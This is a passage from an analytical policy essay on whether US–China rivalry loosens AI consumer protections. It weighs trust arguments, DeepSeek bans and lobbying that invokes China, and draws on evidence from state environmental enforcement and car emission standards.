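In the two-country game described earlier, this argument implies that governments have miscalculated g, the competitive gain from loosening rules. Suppose looser rules add 3 to g by letting a country's companies move faster, but subtract 4 by driving away customers. Then g is −1, and the country loses by loosening even before counting the harm to its residents.

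Even if trust is valuable to companies, they may not protect users without being told to, partly because they share a reputation. A parent who reads that one companion chatbot encouraged a boy to hurt himself may delete a different company's chatbot from her daughter's phone. The careless company loses only some of the customers its carelessness drives away, so it takes less care than would be best for the industry as a whole. A law that binds every company deals with this problem, and careful companies have a reason to support it.

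Dorsey supports the argument with surveys. In China, 83% of people consider AI products more beneficial than harmful, compared with 39% in the United States. In another survey, 72% of respondents said AI regulation was necessary, and 81% said they would be more willing to trust AI if laws governed its responsible use. Dorsey also cites census data showing that only about 10% of American businesses had adopted AI.

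The comparison with China doesn't establish Dorsey's point. Mandates are a poor explanation for the 83%, because even if a government can make people use AI, it can't so easily make them think AI is beneficial. Chinese respondents may be more optimistic because their incomes have grown quickly alongside new technology, or because they think their government keeps AI companies under control. The second explanation would support the trust argument, but a comparison of two countries can't separate it from the first.

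The 81% is more relevant, but it measures what people say they would do, and many people who say they worry about privacy still accept every cookie. The census figure is about businesses, and a plumbing company may have no chatbot simply because it has no use for one.

Changes in behaviour after a law takes effect would be better evidence. Suppose 35% of adults in each of two similar states use AI weekly, and one then passes a strict chatbot law. A year later the share is 41% there and 40% in the other state. The law might account for about one percentage point of the growth, and the other five would probably have happened anyway. If the trust argument is right, weekly use should grow more in the state with the law, and by enough to outweigh however much the law slows companies down.

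The strength of the trust argument probably varies by rule. Siegmann and Anderljung thought that some customers would see EU compliance as a sign of quality, but that a customer-service chatbot might satisfy people less once they are told it is a machine. Parents may well choose an app because it has strict age checks, while many adults would find the same checks a nuisance. The argument is most convincing for protections that users can see and want, and much less so for a restriction on training data that hardly any of them will ever hear about.

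### Distrust of a rival's products

Rivalry can also lead a government to restrict AI products because of where they come from. In October 2026 the US Department of Homeland Security published an order, dated late July, telling federal civilian agencies to remove and stop buying DeepSeek's products and other companies' products developed using DeepSeek. The department's reasons included DeepSeek's use of servers in China and the possibility that Chinese authorities could obtain sensitive American data (Chan 2026, *DeepSeek fires back at U.S. federal agency ban*).

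The fear that a chatbot company will pass on users' conversations is a consumer concern as well as a security one, but the DHS order against DeepSeek protects only government systems. Udinmwen (2026), in *DHS orders federal agencies to eliminate DeepSeek from their systems*, points out that the order does not cover private computers or personal use, so consumers can still share anything they like with DeepSeek.

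Other American measures affect the public more directly. Chan notes that earlier in 2026 the Federal Communications Commission announced a ban on imports of new foreign-made humanoid robots, which observers thought was aimed at China. In 2024 Congress passed the Protecting Americans' Data from Foreign Adversaries Act, which forbids data brokers from selling Americans' sensitive personal data to China, Russia, Iran or North Korea, or to companies they control. A Justice Department rule that took effect in April 2025 restricts bulk transfers of sensitive data to China and several other countries.

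The obvious objection is that these measures depend on who the company or buyer is, and leave the same conduct by domestic firms alone. If a data broker obtained records of people telling a chatbot about their depression, the 2024 Act would stop it from selling them to a company in Shanghai. Unless another law forbade it, the broker could still sell them to an American advertiser or insurer, and the insurer could do a patient more harm with them than the Shanghai company could.

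Restrictions of this kind can also hurt consumers, because DeepSeek's models are mostly free to use and a ban that reached the public would take away a cheap alternative to American chatbots. China's commerce ministry called the federal order discriminatory and promised to respond if it caused substantive harm to China's interests, according to *China vows to firmly protect firms' rights amid US DeepSeek ban* (Zhang, 2026) in the state-run Global Times. A few days before the order became public, Beijing had proposed its own limits on exporting certain advanced AI models.

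Bans also weaken the market-access argument. A Chinese developer that hopes to sell to American families has a reason to meet American child-safety rules. A US ban removes that reason, and users in other countries lose any protections the developer might have extended to them.

Distrust does more for consumers when it leads to rules that apply to everyone. Vogel and Kagan describe alliances of "Baptists and bootleggers", named after the preachers and smugglers who both benefited from American bans on selling alcohol. In trade policy, the Baptists are campaigners who want a strict standard for its own sake, and the bootleggers are domestic firms that expect foreign competitors to struggle with it. American AI companies might, for example, support a law requiring every chatbot provider to let independent auditors check what happens to users' conversations, hoping that DeepSeek would fail the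 audit. Their motive would be selfish, but the auditors would have to inspect the American companies too. Italy's privacy regulator could act against DeepSeek without a new law because the GDPR already applied to every company handling Italians' data.

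## The case that domestic politics decides

The third view is that a country's consumer rules depend mostly on its own voters, parties, courts, scandals and lobbyists. Suppose a companion chatbot encourages a 14-year-old girl to starve herself. Her parents sue, a newspaper prints the conversations, a senator facing re-election holds a hearing, and the company hires lobbyists to narrow the bill that follows. None of this requires a foreign rival, and the bill might turn out the same even if China had no AI industry.

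People who hold this view only need to claim that consumer rules would be much the same without the rivalry. They can accept that the rivalry is real and that governments take it seriously.

### Where a government's preferences come from

Drezner argues in *All Politics Is Global* that governments with large markets still write the world's rules, and that domestic interests shape what they want from those rules. In an essay for the online magazine Cato Unbound (2007), he explained that when two governments align their rules, trade gets easier, but companies and consumers used to the old rules have to change. Businesses that can easily move or adapt tend to do so, while those that can't, such as farms, fight the change politically. As a result, the least globalised parts of an economy end up with the most say. Drezner therefore expected governments to have particular trouble agreeing on rules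 for land, labour and consumer products.

His clearest example is genetically modified food. American companies dominated production and the EU kept tightening its rules, yet neither the US nor the EU changed what the other wanted, and the rest of the world split between them. The two agreed fairly easily on the technical running of the internet but much less on privacy and speech.

This is evidence against a race to the bottom, which should have led both sides to similarly low standards. It is weaker evidence against regulatory chill, since a country's rules can differ from its rival's and still be looser than its citizens want. Jonathan Bach's 2007 review of *All Politics Is Global* also points out that Drezner had only a few cases, from a period of twenty or thirty years. His two great powers, the United States and the EU, were allies. A security rival might change what voters and companies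 want, which Drezner's theory takes as given.

In *How Domestic Institutions Shape the Global Tech War*, Bradford, Li and Waxman (2025) study a security rivalry, the contest over advanced computer chips. They call the usual explanation, that governments respond to threats and relative power, "generally correct", but add that domestic institutions help explain why similar pressures produce different policies. The United States relies on export controls because presidents can impose them without waiting for Congress, while China relies on state investment. Corporate lobbying matters most in the United States, where companies help pay for election campaigns. It is common in the EU too, but money plays a smaller part in elections there, and in China companies ultimately answer to the government.

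Lobbyists have even weakened American measures aimed directly at China. Many members of Congress wanted the government to screen American investment in Chinese technology, but Congress couldn't pass a bill. Business groups, including the US Chamber of Commerce, resisted a broad proposal in 2022, and the measure that followed was an executive order in August 2023 that Bradford and her co-authors call "very modest". If companies can weaken a policy that exists because of the rivalry, they can presumably weaken a rule about chatbots at least as much. But lobbyists and fear of China pushed in opposite directions on investment screening, whereas both often push towards looser consumer rules. When a consumer rule is loosened, it is therefore harder to tell which of them was responsible.

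Voters, by contrast, seem to favour regulation. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a survey in seven countries that asked people how far they agreed that AI requires regulation. Support was highest in Britain and the two rival powers, China and the United States. But people can agree that AI needs regulation without giving the issue much weight when they vote, and an American who agrees may still choose a candidate because of petrol prices.

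*AI regulation* (2025), by the legal scholar Filippo Lancieri and his co-authors Edelson and Bechtold, offers a rather different model, which treats rule-making as a game between governments and companies. Their summary for the website ProMarket sets out the steps. A government decides whether to regulate. If it does, companies comply or evade. The government then steps up enforcement or tolerates the evasion, and companies can finally leave the market. If the large companies comply and nobody pursues the small ones that don't, the protection consumers actually get varies by app.

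In this game, a government may leave AI unregulated because the harm looks small, because enforcement would cost too much, or because companies have captured the regulator, so it serves them instead of the public. Lancieri and his co-authors say that technology companies captured Ireland's privacy regulator, which prevented enforcement of the GDPR. If they are right, Europeans lost protection for reasons that had little to do with China.

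Across countries, they expect "strategic fragmentation", in which governments insist on their own rules where they care most, for instance over training data and computing infrastructure, and cooperate where they benefit. They consider a Brussels effect for AI unlikely in the short to medium term, mainly because AI regulation has become entangled with geopolitical competition and industrial policy. A user's protection would then depend heavily on the politics of the country she lives in. Rivalry would still matter on this account, because it makes governments less willing to follow foreign rules and so leaves more decisions to domestic politics.

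### China as a lobbying argument

Some critics go further and say that companies bring up "the race" mainly to defeat rules they would oppose anyway. Samm Sacks, a China specialist at the think tank New America, described the temptation in Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*: "attach the word China to anything and you can get it done".

In 2023 the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of large technology companies, collected examples of arguments that antitrust action would help China or harm national security. In 2018 a photographer captured Mark Zuckerberg's notes for a congressional hearing. If asked about breaking up Facebook, he was to say that it "strengthens Chinese companies". In 2021 an industry group whose members included Amazon, Apple, Google and Facebook published a paper arguing that several antitrust bills would endanger national security. Twelve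 former security officials then made much the same argument in a letter, and Politico found that all twelve had ties to organisations that large technology companies funded or were linked to.

Those examples concern the size of companies, but two others are closer to consumer protection. Zuckerberg warned in 2018 that requiring people's consent for facial recognition could leave American companies behind Chinese ones. In 2022 an executive at the US Chamber of Commerce made a similar objection to a federal privacy bill, citing a "global race with China". That same year, the Chamber resisted government review of American investment abroad. A dislike of government restrictions is the simpler explanation for both of the Chamber's positions, though it is possible to hold both sincerely, for example by believing that open markets are how America wins.

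Transformer describes more recent lobbying that invokes competition with China, and some of the money behind it. OpenAI's 2025 submission to the White House mentions China more than 30 times and invokes it in support of every proposal, including looser copyright limits on training data. The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website warning that a Californian bill on safety testing would "let China take the lead on AI". The American Edge Project, which Meta funds, ran advertisements about the race with China, and its chief executive said that a patchwork of state laws would let China "surge ahead". In August 2025, Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, started a political fund that raised more than $100 million to support candidates friendly to AI and oppose policies that might help China win.

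Some of these figures are weaker evidence than others. Transformer also mentions President Trump's record $239 million inauguration fund, but Nvidia, Microsoft, Qualcomm, Alphabet, Amazon and Meta each gave $1 million, together about 2.5% of the total. Even large donations don't establish that a company is insincere, since one that truly feared China would also spend money on the subject. Transformer discloses that its own main funder, a foundation concerned with global catastrophic risks, also funded think tanks that helped shape the Biden administration's policy on AI and China.

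Better evidence is that people have used the race to justify many different policies. Under President Biden, officials restricted chip sales to China to win it. Nvidia says that America wins by sharing its technology with the world, and David Sacks, who was President Trump's adviser on AI, argued that it was better for Chinese systems to run on American chips. If people can cite the same rivalry as a reason both to sell chips and to refuse to sell them, something else must decide between the two, and domestic alliances are a good candidate.

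Companies and their allies also tend to describe China as a place without rules. ITIF, a Washington think tank, says in *Foreign Regulations Are Undermining Western AI Competitiveness and Benefiting China* (2026) that Chinese competitors face "no comparable burden at home". AI Now had disputed earlier claims of this kind, citing China's growing body of data-protection law and its antitrust actions against Alibaba and Tencent, though it did not claim that China enforces its privacy rules well.

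### Insincere arguments can still change votes

The argument about China may work even if every company that makes it is being cynical. Suppose a privacy bill needs the votes of 51 of 100 senators. Forty-seven are certain to support it and 47 are certain to oppose it. Of the six undecided senators, four would normally vote yes and two no, so the bill would pass 51 to 49. Lobbyists then persuade two of those four that the bill would help China, and it fails 49 to 51. Forty-nine of the 51 opponents would have voted no anyway, though some of them probably gave speeches about China. The bill still failed because of the rivalry, since a warning about a country that was not a rival would not have changed the other two votes.

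There is some evidence that legislators listen. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026) analyses Senate hearings on AI from 2023 and 2024 and finds that industry witnesses often invoked hostility between nations. A number of senators then took up the connection between unfettered AI development and American values, though they may already have believed it. Abiri likewise considers fear of falling behind a powerful political argument against regulation. AI Now, though sceptical, says the race has perhaps been the most productive argument for government funding of AI.

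The argument doesn't always succeed. In his July 2021 order on competition, President Biden said that the answer to foreign monopolies was more competition at home, not tolerance of domestic monopolies. This came close to directly rejecting the talking point in Zuckerberg's notes.

A false story about an AI race could also start a real one. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) quotes the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who concludes that American actors have constructed almost all of the story that China is racing towards superintelligence. (Ó hÉigeartaigh also co-wrote the research behind Transformer's article, so the two are not independent.) But the same work warns that China may feel forced to race if the story spreads. According to Computer Weekly's *Martha Lane Fox and other experts see AI arms race as damaging*, contributors to a Cambridge essay series share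 this worry and add that the story narrows the choices politicians think they have.

The rivalry matters to a rule if the rule would have been different without it, and this can be true even when lobbyists use the rivalry as an argument.

### Separating rivalry from other causes

The effect of rivalry on consumer protection is hard to establish because so much changed at once. The United States imposed sweeping controls on chip exports to China in October 2022, and ChatGPT appeared the following month. As the rivalry intensified, chatbots spread to hundreds of millions of people, newspapers reported on the harm they did, and Americans elected a president who favoured deregulation. A researcher who plotted the intensity of the rivalry against the number of consumer rules could mistake the effect of an election for proof that rivalry loosens rules. Likewise, if scandals lead to child-safety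 laws while tension with China is rising, rivalry will appear to strengthen protection.

The revocation of President Biden's executive order on AI is an extreme case. President Trump revoked it on January 20, 2025, the day he took office and the day DeepSeek released its R1 model. David Sacks later said the model showed that Trump had been right to revoke the order. R1 may have been a good justification for the revocation, but it is very unlikely to have been the reason, since it was released the same day.

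Three checks can help with the record of particular countries.

An official's public mention of China is weak evidence that rivalry led to a rule change, since mentioning China is easy and may win votes. Private notes, or a change of mind by an official who used to support the rule, are stronger evidence. If mentioning China is as useful in Washington as Samm Sacks suggests, an American official who drops a rule without mentioning China probably had other reasons.

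One way to judge whether rivalry or domestic politics drove a change in consumer protection is to check which kind of event came before it. DeepSeek's release is a rivalry event, while an election, a court ruling or a teenager's death is a domestic one. Laws take months or years to pass, so the date when someone weakened a draft is often more useful than the date of the final vote. This check works badly for slow pressure, because a government that has worried about China for a decade may act on that worry in any week.

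**Did rules unrelated to the AI race change in the same direction?** Suppose a new government scraps three of its ten rules on AI products, and also three of its ten rules on mattresses, e-scooters and payday loans. A general dislike of regulation would explain both. If it scraps six of the AI rules instead, the extra three need another explanation, which could be great-power rivalry or more effective lobbying by AI companies. Comparing AI with another rich industry outside the race, such as gambling, would help separate the two. The same check applies when rules tighten. If a legislature restricts chatbots for children just after restricting social media for them, pressure from worried parents is a more likely cause than competition with China.

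The checks can disagree, as they do for an order that President Trump planned to sign on May 21, 2026. The order set out a voluntary framework for companies to share new models with the government before releasing them, according to Semafor's *Trump postpones signing AI and cybersecurity order* (2026). It was not a consumer rule, but journalists covered the decision closely. Lawfare reported that the White House called off the ceremony about three hours beforehand, when some of the invited executives were already flying to Washington. Associated Press' *Trump says he's postponing signing an executive order on AI* (2026) quotes Trump as saying "We're leading China, we're leading everybody," and he said he didn't want to endanger that lead.

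The timing of the delay points to domestic lobbying, although officials' statements make rivalry look like the cause. Kahn (2026), in *Tech billionaires convince Trump to back off AI executive order*, reports that Sacks and Zuckerberg played a key role in persuading Trump not to sign, although much of his own political base favours regulating AI. Trump was also speaking at an event about loosening an unrelated federal rule on refrigerants. Twelve days later the White House released a version of the order anyway, when America's lead over China was presumably about the same. Most likely, lobbyists wanted the order stopped and Trump found the argument about China persuasive, so the delay may have needed both the lobbying and that argument.

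## Do governments loosen rules to compete? Evidence from environmental enforcement

American environmental law offers a cleaner test of competition than AI policy. Researchers can compare nearly fifty states that compete for factories and mines while enforcing the same federal laws under the same president. The federal Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) sets standards for air, water and hazardous waste and authorises states to enforce them. *Assessing State Susceptibility to Environmental Regulatory Competition* (Konisky, 2007) reports that state agencies carried out 96% of inspections under the Clean Water Act in 2003. It also quotes the economist Hilary Sigman, who wrote that authorised states have "quite a free hand to conduct (or ignore) the program". A governor who wants to attract a chemical plant can therefore cut inspections without changing the law.

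### A test for a race to the bottom

States might enforce less when their competitors do because they imitate one another, tightening together in some years and loosening together in others. Evidence that they loosen together is therefore not enough to show that they do so to compete.

Suppose a state inspects 20% of its factories each year and its competitors inspect 10%. Fearing that investors will go elsewhere, the state cuts its rate to 14%. If the state instead inspects 10% and its competitors 20%, it already has the advantage, and a government that cares only about attracting factories has no reason to change its rate. A race to the bottom should therefore produce an asymmetric response, in which a state relaxes enforcement when it is stricter than its competitors but does not tighten enforcement when it is laxer.

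| Pattern | When a state is stricter than its competitors | When a state is laxer than its competitors |
|---|---|---|
| Race to the bottom | It loosens | It stays put |
| Race to the top | It stays put | It tightens |
| Imitation | It loosens | It tightens |

Researchers often model a state's enforcement as the sum of the effects of its own circumstances, such as income and unemployment, and δ times the weighted average of its competitors' enforcement. If enforcement is measured in logarithms, a δ of 0.8 means that when competitors cut enforcement by 10%, the state cuts its own by about 8%. Researchers can test for a race to the bottom by estimating δ separately for states that are stricter than their competitors and states that are laxer. In a race to the bottom, δ would be above zero for the stricter states and about zero for the laxer ones.

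The estimate can be wrong because states may influence each other. If Ohio and Indiana cut inspections in the same year, either could have reacted to the other. To address this, Konisky predicts competitors' enforcement from characteristics such as their income and population, and uses the predictions in place of the actual figures. Ohio's inspectors have hardly any effect on Indiana's population, so any relationship between Indiana's predicted enforcement and Ohio's actual enforcement should reflect Indiana's influence on Ohio.

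### Conflicting results

Woods (2006), in *Interstate Competition and Environmental Regulation*, found a race to the bottom in states' enforcement of surface mining rules. States that had been stricter than their regional competitors cut back enforcement, while states that had been laxer did not respond. The data covered violations and stop-work orders per mine in 23 states from 1987 to 1999, according to *Environmental Federalism* (Millimet 2014), a survey of this research.

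Konisky (2007), in *Regulatory Competition and Environmental Enforcement*, studied US states' inspections and punitive actions for air, water and hazardous waste between 1985 and 2000. When competitors changed their enforcement by 10%, a state reacted strongly, changing its own by 5% to 15%. But states followed their competitors upwards as well as downwards, which looks more like imitation than loosening rules to compete.

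Per Fredriksson and Daniel Millimet had already found nearly the opposite of Woods's result in a 2002 study, which Millimet's survey summarises. They measured each state's strictness by manufacturers' spending on pollution control, adjusted for the state's mix of industries. They found that states moved towards stricter neighbours and ignored laxer ones, as in a race to the top.

The studies may disagree partly because they use different measures. Spending on pollution control reflects federal rules and companies' own decisions as well as the work of state inspectors, so a state could enforce its rules less while its factories spent more. Counts of inspections and penalties are better evidence of what state governments chose to do, though a state may also issue fewer penalties because its mines have started obeying the law.

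In a second study, *Is there a 'California effect' in US environmental policymaking?*, Fredriksson and Millimet (2002) looked for signs that California led other states to raise their environmental standards. Using data on factories' pollution-control spending from 1977 to 1994, they found at best a minor role for California, and its immediate neighbours did not appear to follow it. California's reputation as a leader comes from its limits on car emissions, which are market-access rules, but factories' spending mostly reflects process rules, which there is less reason to expect other states to copy. Swire (1996), in *The Race to Laxity and the Race to Undesirability*, had similarly argued that Vogel's theory applied only to a very limited subset of environmental laws.

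### Why states react to each other

If states relax enforcement because they fear losing investment, the states most vulnerable to losing it should react the most. Konisky tested this prediction in his susceptibility study by comparing states whose industries could move easily with states whose industries had expensive plants that made moving difficult. He ran six tests, one for inspections and one for punitive actions under each of the three federal laws. States with less mobile industries reacted in five of the tests, while those with mobile industries showed no reaction in any.

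States with small economies fitted the theory a little better. Only they reacted in three of the six tests, but only states with large economies reacted in the other three. In *Assessing U.S. State Susceptibility to Environmental Regulatory Competition*, Konisky (2009) tested this again using an index that included unemployment and manufacturing jobs, and found little evidence that vulnerable states responded more.

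These results fit poorly with the idea that states compete because companies can move. Millimet's survey suggests that a better explanation may be "yardstick competition", in which voters judge their officials by comparing their state with others, so officials try not to stand out. In 1996 the legal scholar Kirsten Engel surveyed eighty state regulators, who on average agreed strongly that their standards should be about as strict as those of neighbouring states. An agency director can defend an average inspection rate more easily than an unusually high one, whether or not a factory is threatening to leave.

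But officials do worry about investment. *Regulator Attitudes and the Environmental Race to the Bottom Argument* reports Konisky's survey of senior managers in state environmental agencies. According to Millimet, Konisky sent it to 1,459 people in 2005 and about a third replied. More than 60% said other states' actions influenced their own state, but only a little over 10% thought the effect was significant. Almost 60% said concern about the impact on industry had been fairly or very important in discouraging a stricter standard. Just over a quarter said the same about decisions to allow more pollution.

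The managers reported regulatory chill about twice as often as outright loosening. The true difference could be smaller, because blocking a new standard is less embarrassing to admit than letting a factory pollute more.

Some states have "no more stringent" laws, which try to stop environmental agencies from regulating pollution more strictly than federal law requires. *An Environmental Race to the Bottom?* (Woods, 2021) found that economic competition helped spread these laws, both among neighbouring states and among a wider group of economic peers. So competition seems to affect the rules themselves as well as their enforcement.

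### A longer test

Konisky and Woods, two political scientists whose earlier results had conflicted, later tested the theory together in *The Environmental Race to the Bottom, Revisited*. They studied 35 years of state enforcement of federal rules on surface mining and air pollution, and found the asymmetry that a race to the bottom predicts. In mining, the asymmetry was stronger under Republican presidents.

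Konisky had studied air pollution before without finding this pattern, so including mining can't fully explain the new result. The longer period is a likely reason. Researchers need more data to detect an asymmetry than a simple reaction, because they have to estimate separate responses for strict and lax states. Konisky's earlier air data covered 47 states over 16 years, or 752 observations, and 35 years of data on the same states would provide more than twice as many. States may also have begun to compete differently after 2000, in which case the earlier result was right for its time. The methods may matter too, since Woods originally compared each state's enforcement with its competitors' in the previous year, while Konisky modelled reactions within the same year.

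The effect could be stronger under Republican presidents partly because Washington watches state mining agencies less closely, which gives states more freedom to go easy on their mines. Bloomberg Law's *Trump Coal Regulator to Boost State Role in Mining Oversight* (2026) describes a recent change of this kind. In February 2026 the federal mining office moved to lift 2024 requirements that had made it easier for citizens to compel coal operators to address potential violations. Conservationists warned that enforcement would slow. The office's director, Lanny Erdos, argued that the earlier policy had gone too far in limiting coordination.

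If this explanation is right, domestic politics affects how much competition matters. But according to Millimet, an earlier study by the economist Arik Levinson found little evidence that states reacted more strongly to one another after President Reagan gave them more control over environmental policy in the 1980s. Levinson used pollution-control spending for that comparison, however, which may not reflect changes in how often inspectors visit.

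Governments can race to the bottom in enforcement without the air getting dirtier. Millimet reviews several studies of the Reagan years, and none found that the shift to the states clearly raised emissions. Some found that emissions fell. Levinson replied that the important comparison is with the rules a government would have chosen if it had considered the whole country's welfare. Improving air quality is therefore compatible with the "political drag" described earlier.

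One can also accept that competition loosens rules and think this is good. The law professor Richard Revesz argued that states competing for industry would choose looser standards because their residents would gain more from economic growth than they lost from pollution. Swire thought Revesz expected too much of state officials, who can't measure all the costs and benefits of each decision and don't automatically do what their citizens want. Pollution also crosses state lines, so some of the people it harms can't vote against the officials who allowed it.

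### Whether polluters move

Strict rules mostly don't seem to drive polluting industry away, which makes officials' fears less reasonable. *Are Developed Countries Outsourcing Pollution?* (Levinson, 2023) reviewed the evidence and concluded that it does not show that environmental regulation causes countries to outsource pollution. Rich countries' imports have even shifted towards goods from cleaner industries.

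ProMarket's *Concerns About Green Regulation Pushing Industry to Pollution Havens May Be Overstated* (2026) discusses a study by Irfan Saleem and Giray Gozgor of trade between South Asia and rich countries. Some of South Asia's polluting exports had grown, as they would if dirty industry were moving to places with weaker rules, but the pattern was weaker and less consistent in individual industries. Changes in demand and supply chains seemed to matter at least as much as regulation.

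There is better evidence for relocation in particular industries and companies. Karlsson (2025), in *Do stringent environmental regulations really hurt competitiveness?*, studied trade among 31 countries from 1990 to 2006 and found that strict environmental policy reduced exports of polluting goods, but only in some manufacturing sectors. *Exporting Pollution* found that multinational companies based in countries with strict policies tend to pollute in countries with weaker ones. These findings are compatible with Levinson's conclusion about trade as a whole, because some companies can move production more easily than others. A cement works depends on local customers and infrastructure, while a multinational may already have a plant in another country where it can increase production.

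Chiappini and Gerard (2025), in *Environmental regulation and foreign direct investments*, also found that countries with weaker rules attract more foreign investment, but that investors responded more to formal policy than to enforcement. If companies choosing between American states behave the same way, a state that cuts inspections may attract little new investment.

States could still have reasons to loosen enforcement. They can cut inspections without a vote in the legislature, and few people notice. Officials may also overestimate what they will gain. In Konisky's survey, more than 70% of managers thought environmental regulations were fairly or very important to companies' choice of location, although they ranked taxes, labour and transport higher. Millimet points out that governments will compete if they think companies can move, even when the companies can't. In the two-country game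 described earlier, such governments would be overestimating g, the competitive gain from loosening rules.

### What applies to AI

The environmental studies mostly cover process rules, while most consumer rules for AI are market-access rules. The evidence therefore applies best to rules on where and how companies develop AI, such as limits on a data centre's electricity use. ProMarket describes technology companies as footloose, so governments may feel more pressure to loosen those rules than to loosen the rules for a steelworks.

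The closest parallel in consumer protection is weak enforcement of an unchanged law. A regulator worried about slowing down its country's AI companies can open fewer investigations or settle for a promise to do better. As with mines, hardly anyone outside the agency might notice.

However, when Ohio inspects fewer factories, only factories in Ohio benefit, whereas when a national regulator stops investigating chatbots, foreign companies that sell chatbots in the country benefit too. A government that wanted to help its own companies against a rival's would therefore do better to enforce the law selectively. Suppose an American and a Chinese chatbot both collect children's data illegally, and the American regulator fines only the Chinese company. A pattern of such cases would be evidence that rivalry was weakening enforcement. If the regulator fined neither company, budget cuts or a general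 dislike of regulation would be at least as plausible an explanation as rivalry.

American states also compete under a federal government that sets minimum standards and can enforce the pollution laws itself where a state isn't authorised to. No government has that power over the United States and China, so they could loosen their rules further than a state can.

Countries sometimes follow one another towards stricter commitments, too. Millimet describes a study by Ronald Davies and Helen Naughton of 139 countries and 110 environmental agreements between 1980 and 1999. When a country's neighbours joined 10% more agreements, the country joined about 1.5% more, and countries mainly followed the decisions of rich ones. But the effect is small, and a country that signs an agreement may do little to enforce it.

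Researchers will find it hard to repeat Konisky and Woods's test for AI. Two great powers provide far fewer comparisons than 47 states, and what a chatbot tells a teenager in private is harder to inspect than a mine. The number of fines would also be misleading without an estimate of how many companies were breaking the law. Researchers would learn more by following similar complaints against domestic and foreign companies to see which ones the regulator pursued.

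## Do exporters carry stricter foreign standards home? Evidence from cars and chemicals

Limits on car exhaust or shoe dye are market-access rules, so Vogel's California effect should be easier to find in them than in the rules for American factories and mines. The effect could reach people in the exporter's country de facto, if the exporter voluntarily sells them products that meet the stricter foreign standard, or de jure, if the exporter persuades its government to adopt the foreign rule.

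### Car exports and exhaust limits

In *Does the 'California effect' operate across borders?*, Perkins and Neumayer explain why a carmaker that already builds clean cars for export may want a law before it sells them at home too. Cleaner engines cost more, and they work reliably only with better fuel, which refineries mostly don't supply until the government makes them.

Suppose a cleaner engine adds $400 to the cost of a car. An exporter that puts it in every car saves $150 per car by running a single production line, but the cars it sells at home still cost $250 more to build than those of a local rival with the old engine. Many buyers will choose the cheaper car. If the government requires cleaner engines, the rival has to pay the $400 too, and perhaps more, since it has never built one.

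Perkins and Neumayer tested whether countries that export cars to strict markets have stricter rules themselves. They graded the exhaust standards of up to 147 developing countries from 0 (nothing as strict as Euro 1, the EU standard of 1992) to 4 (equivalent to Euro 4). For each country, they then multiplied the value of its exports of cars and parts to each destination by the destination's own grade (up to 5) and added up the results. A country that sells $2 billion of cars to a grade 5 market and $1 billion to a grade 1 market scores 11, while a country with those amounts reversed scores 7.

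Countries with higher scores in 2003–2007 tended to have stricter standards in 2008. After allowing for income, the number of cars on the road and foreign investment in the car industry, a rise of one standard deviation in the score was associated with 90.2% higher odds of having a standard one grade stricter, equivalent to moving from an even chance to about 66%. A rise of one standard deviation in foreign investment was associated with 44.7% higher odds, equivalent to moving from an even chance to about 59%. A country's general openness to trade made no clear difference, which suggests that what a country exports, and to whom, matters more than how much it trades.

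The result for exports also held when Perkins and Neumayer compared each country with itself between 1993 and 2008. When standards rose in the places that bought a country's cars, its own standards tended to rise the following year. The result for investment disappeared in this comparison, though they had to fill many gaps in the investment data with zeros. Franckx (2014), in *Regulatory emission limits for mobile sources and the Porter hypothesis*, reviewed this research and called the evidence on exports relatively strong and the evidence on investment mixed. A trade association for makers of emissions-control equipment, who sell more when standards rise, paid for the review, but Franckx's summary fairly describes these results.

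Perkins and Neumayer didn't observe any lobbying. A government might instead follow the example of its trading partners, or tighten its standards to help its carmakers sell abroad. Either would still be an effect of strict foreign markets. For consumers, the bigger limitation is that the study graded laws, so a country could score 4 even if nobody ever tested a car there.

### Pressure from other exporters

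Exporters also face competition from one another. Saikawa (2013), in *Policy Diffusion of Emission Standards*, studied when 129 countries first adopted emission limits strict enough to require catalytic converters, which clean a car's exhaust. Between 1980 and 2000, countries were more likely to adopt such limits if a large share of their car exports went to places that already had them.

Countries were also more likely to adopt the stricter standards if their exporters were easy to replace. A country that supplies 3% of the imported cars in a few markets could lose those sales to a competitor more easily than one that supplies half of a neighbour's imported cars. Fitting catalytic converters is one way for the smaller supplier to convince buyers that its cars are good. The evidence of pressure from competitors was weaker for developing countries alone.

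Saikawa had to estimate transport pollution from carbon dioxide emissions. That estimate didn't clearly affect when a country adopted the limits, which counts somewhat against the simplest domestic explanation, that governments tighten the rules when the air gets bad. But smog in a capital city can alarm voters without changing the national figures much. Richer countries were also more likely to adopt the limits, whatever their exports.

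By 2009, 67 countries had adopted limits of this kind, and none had repealed them. China adopted European standards in 2000. Saikawa interviewed 41 managers, researchers, local officials and professors there, and learned that companies with the necessary technology had lobbied for the standards while other domestic companies strongly opposed them. The central government wanted cleaner air and wanted cars to become a "pillar industry".

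China's carmakers sold almost nothing abroad until the early 1990s, and their exports were still small in 2000. The hope of future exports probably mattered more than actual exports, and foreign companies with joint ventures in China may have mattered too. Still, the Chinese government tightened a product rule partly to compete, which people who expect only a race to the bottom would not predict.

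Saikawa also found that car exports were roughly twice as large when both the exporting and the importing country had standards as when only the exporter did. The pattern didn't hold for lower-middle-income countries, which exported more after adopting standards whether or not the importing countries had them. Some of the relationship may be reverse causation, since a government that expects its car exports to grow has a reason to adopt its customers' rules.

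### Why German carmakers wanted stricter rules

In 1970 the United States passed a law requiring new cars to emit 90% less of certain pollutants. Germany and Britain, Europe's two large car exporters, proposed that Europe adopt the American limits. France sold few cars in the United States and, according to Saikawa, vetoed the idea. Europe settled on weaker limits.

Germany tried again in the 1980s, when many Germans were worried about acid rain. Its carmakers already made cars for the American market that could meet stricter limits, while some of their European competitors did not. Perkins and Neumayer write that this considerably strengthened the German government's support for tighter rules across the European Community. In 1990, according to Franckx, European environment ministers decided that new cars sold from 1993 had to meet the 1987 American standards. The alliance of worried citizens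 and well-prepared exporters fits Vogel's theory closely, but the whole process took more than twenty years.

The same industry resisted a later EU target of 130 grams of carbon dioxide per kilometre. The German broadcaster DW quoted a Porsche spokesman saying the company could not reach it, "not now, not ever". German carmakers tended to prefer a trading scheme, in which Porsche could buy emission points from a maker of small cars. They had favoured strict pollutant limits that their exported cars already met, but this target would have forced them to redesign their most profitable models or pay.

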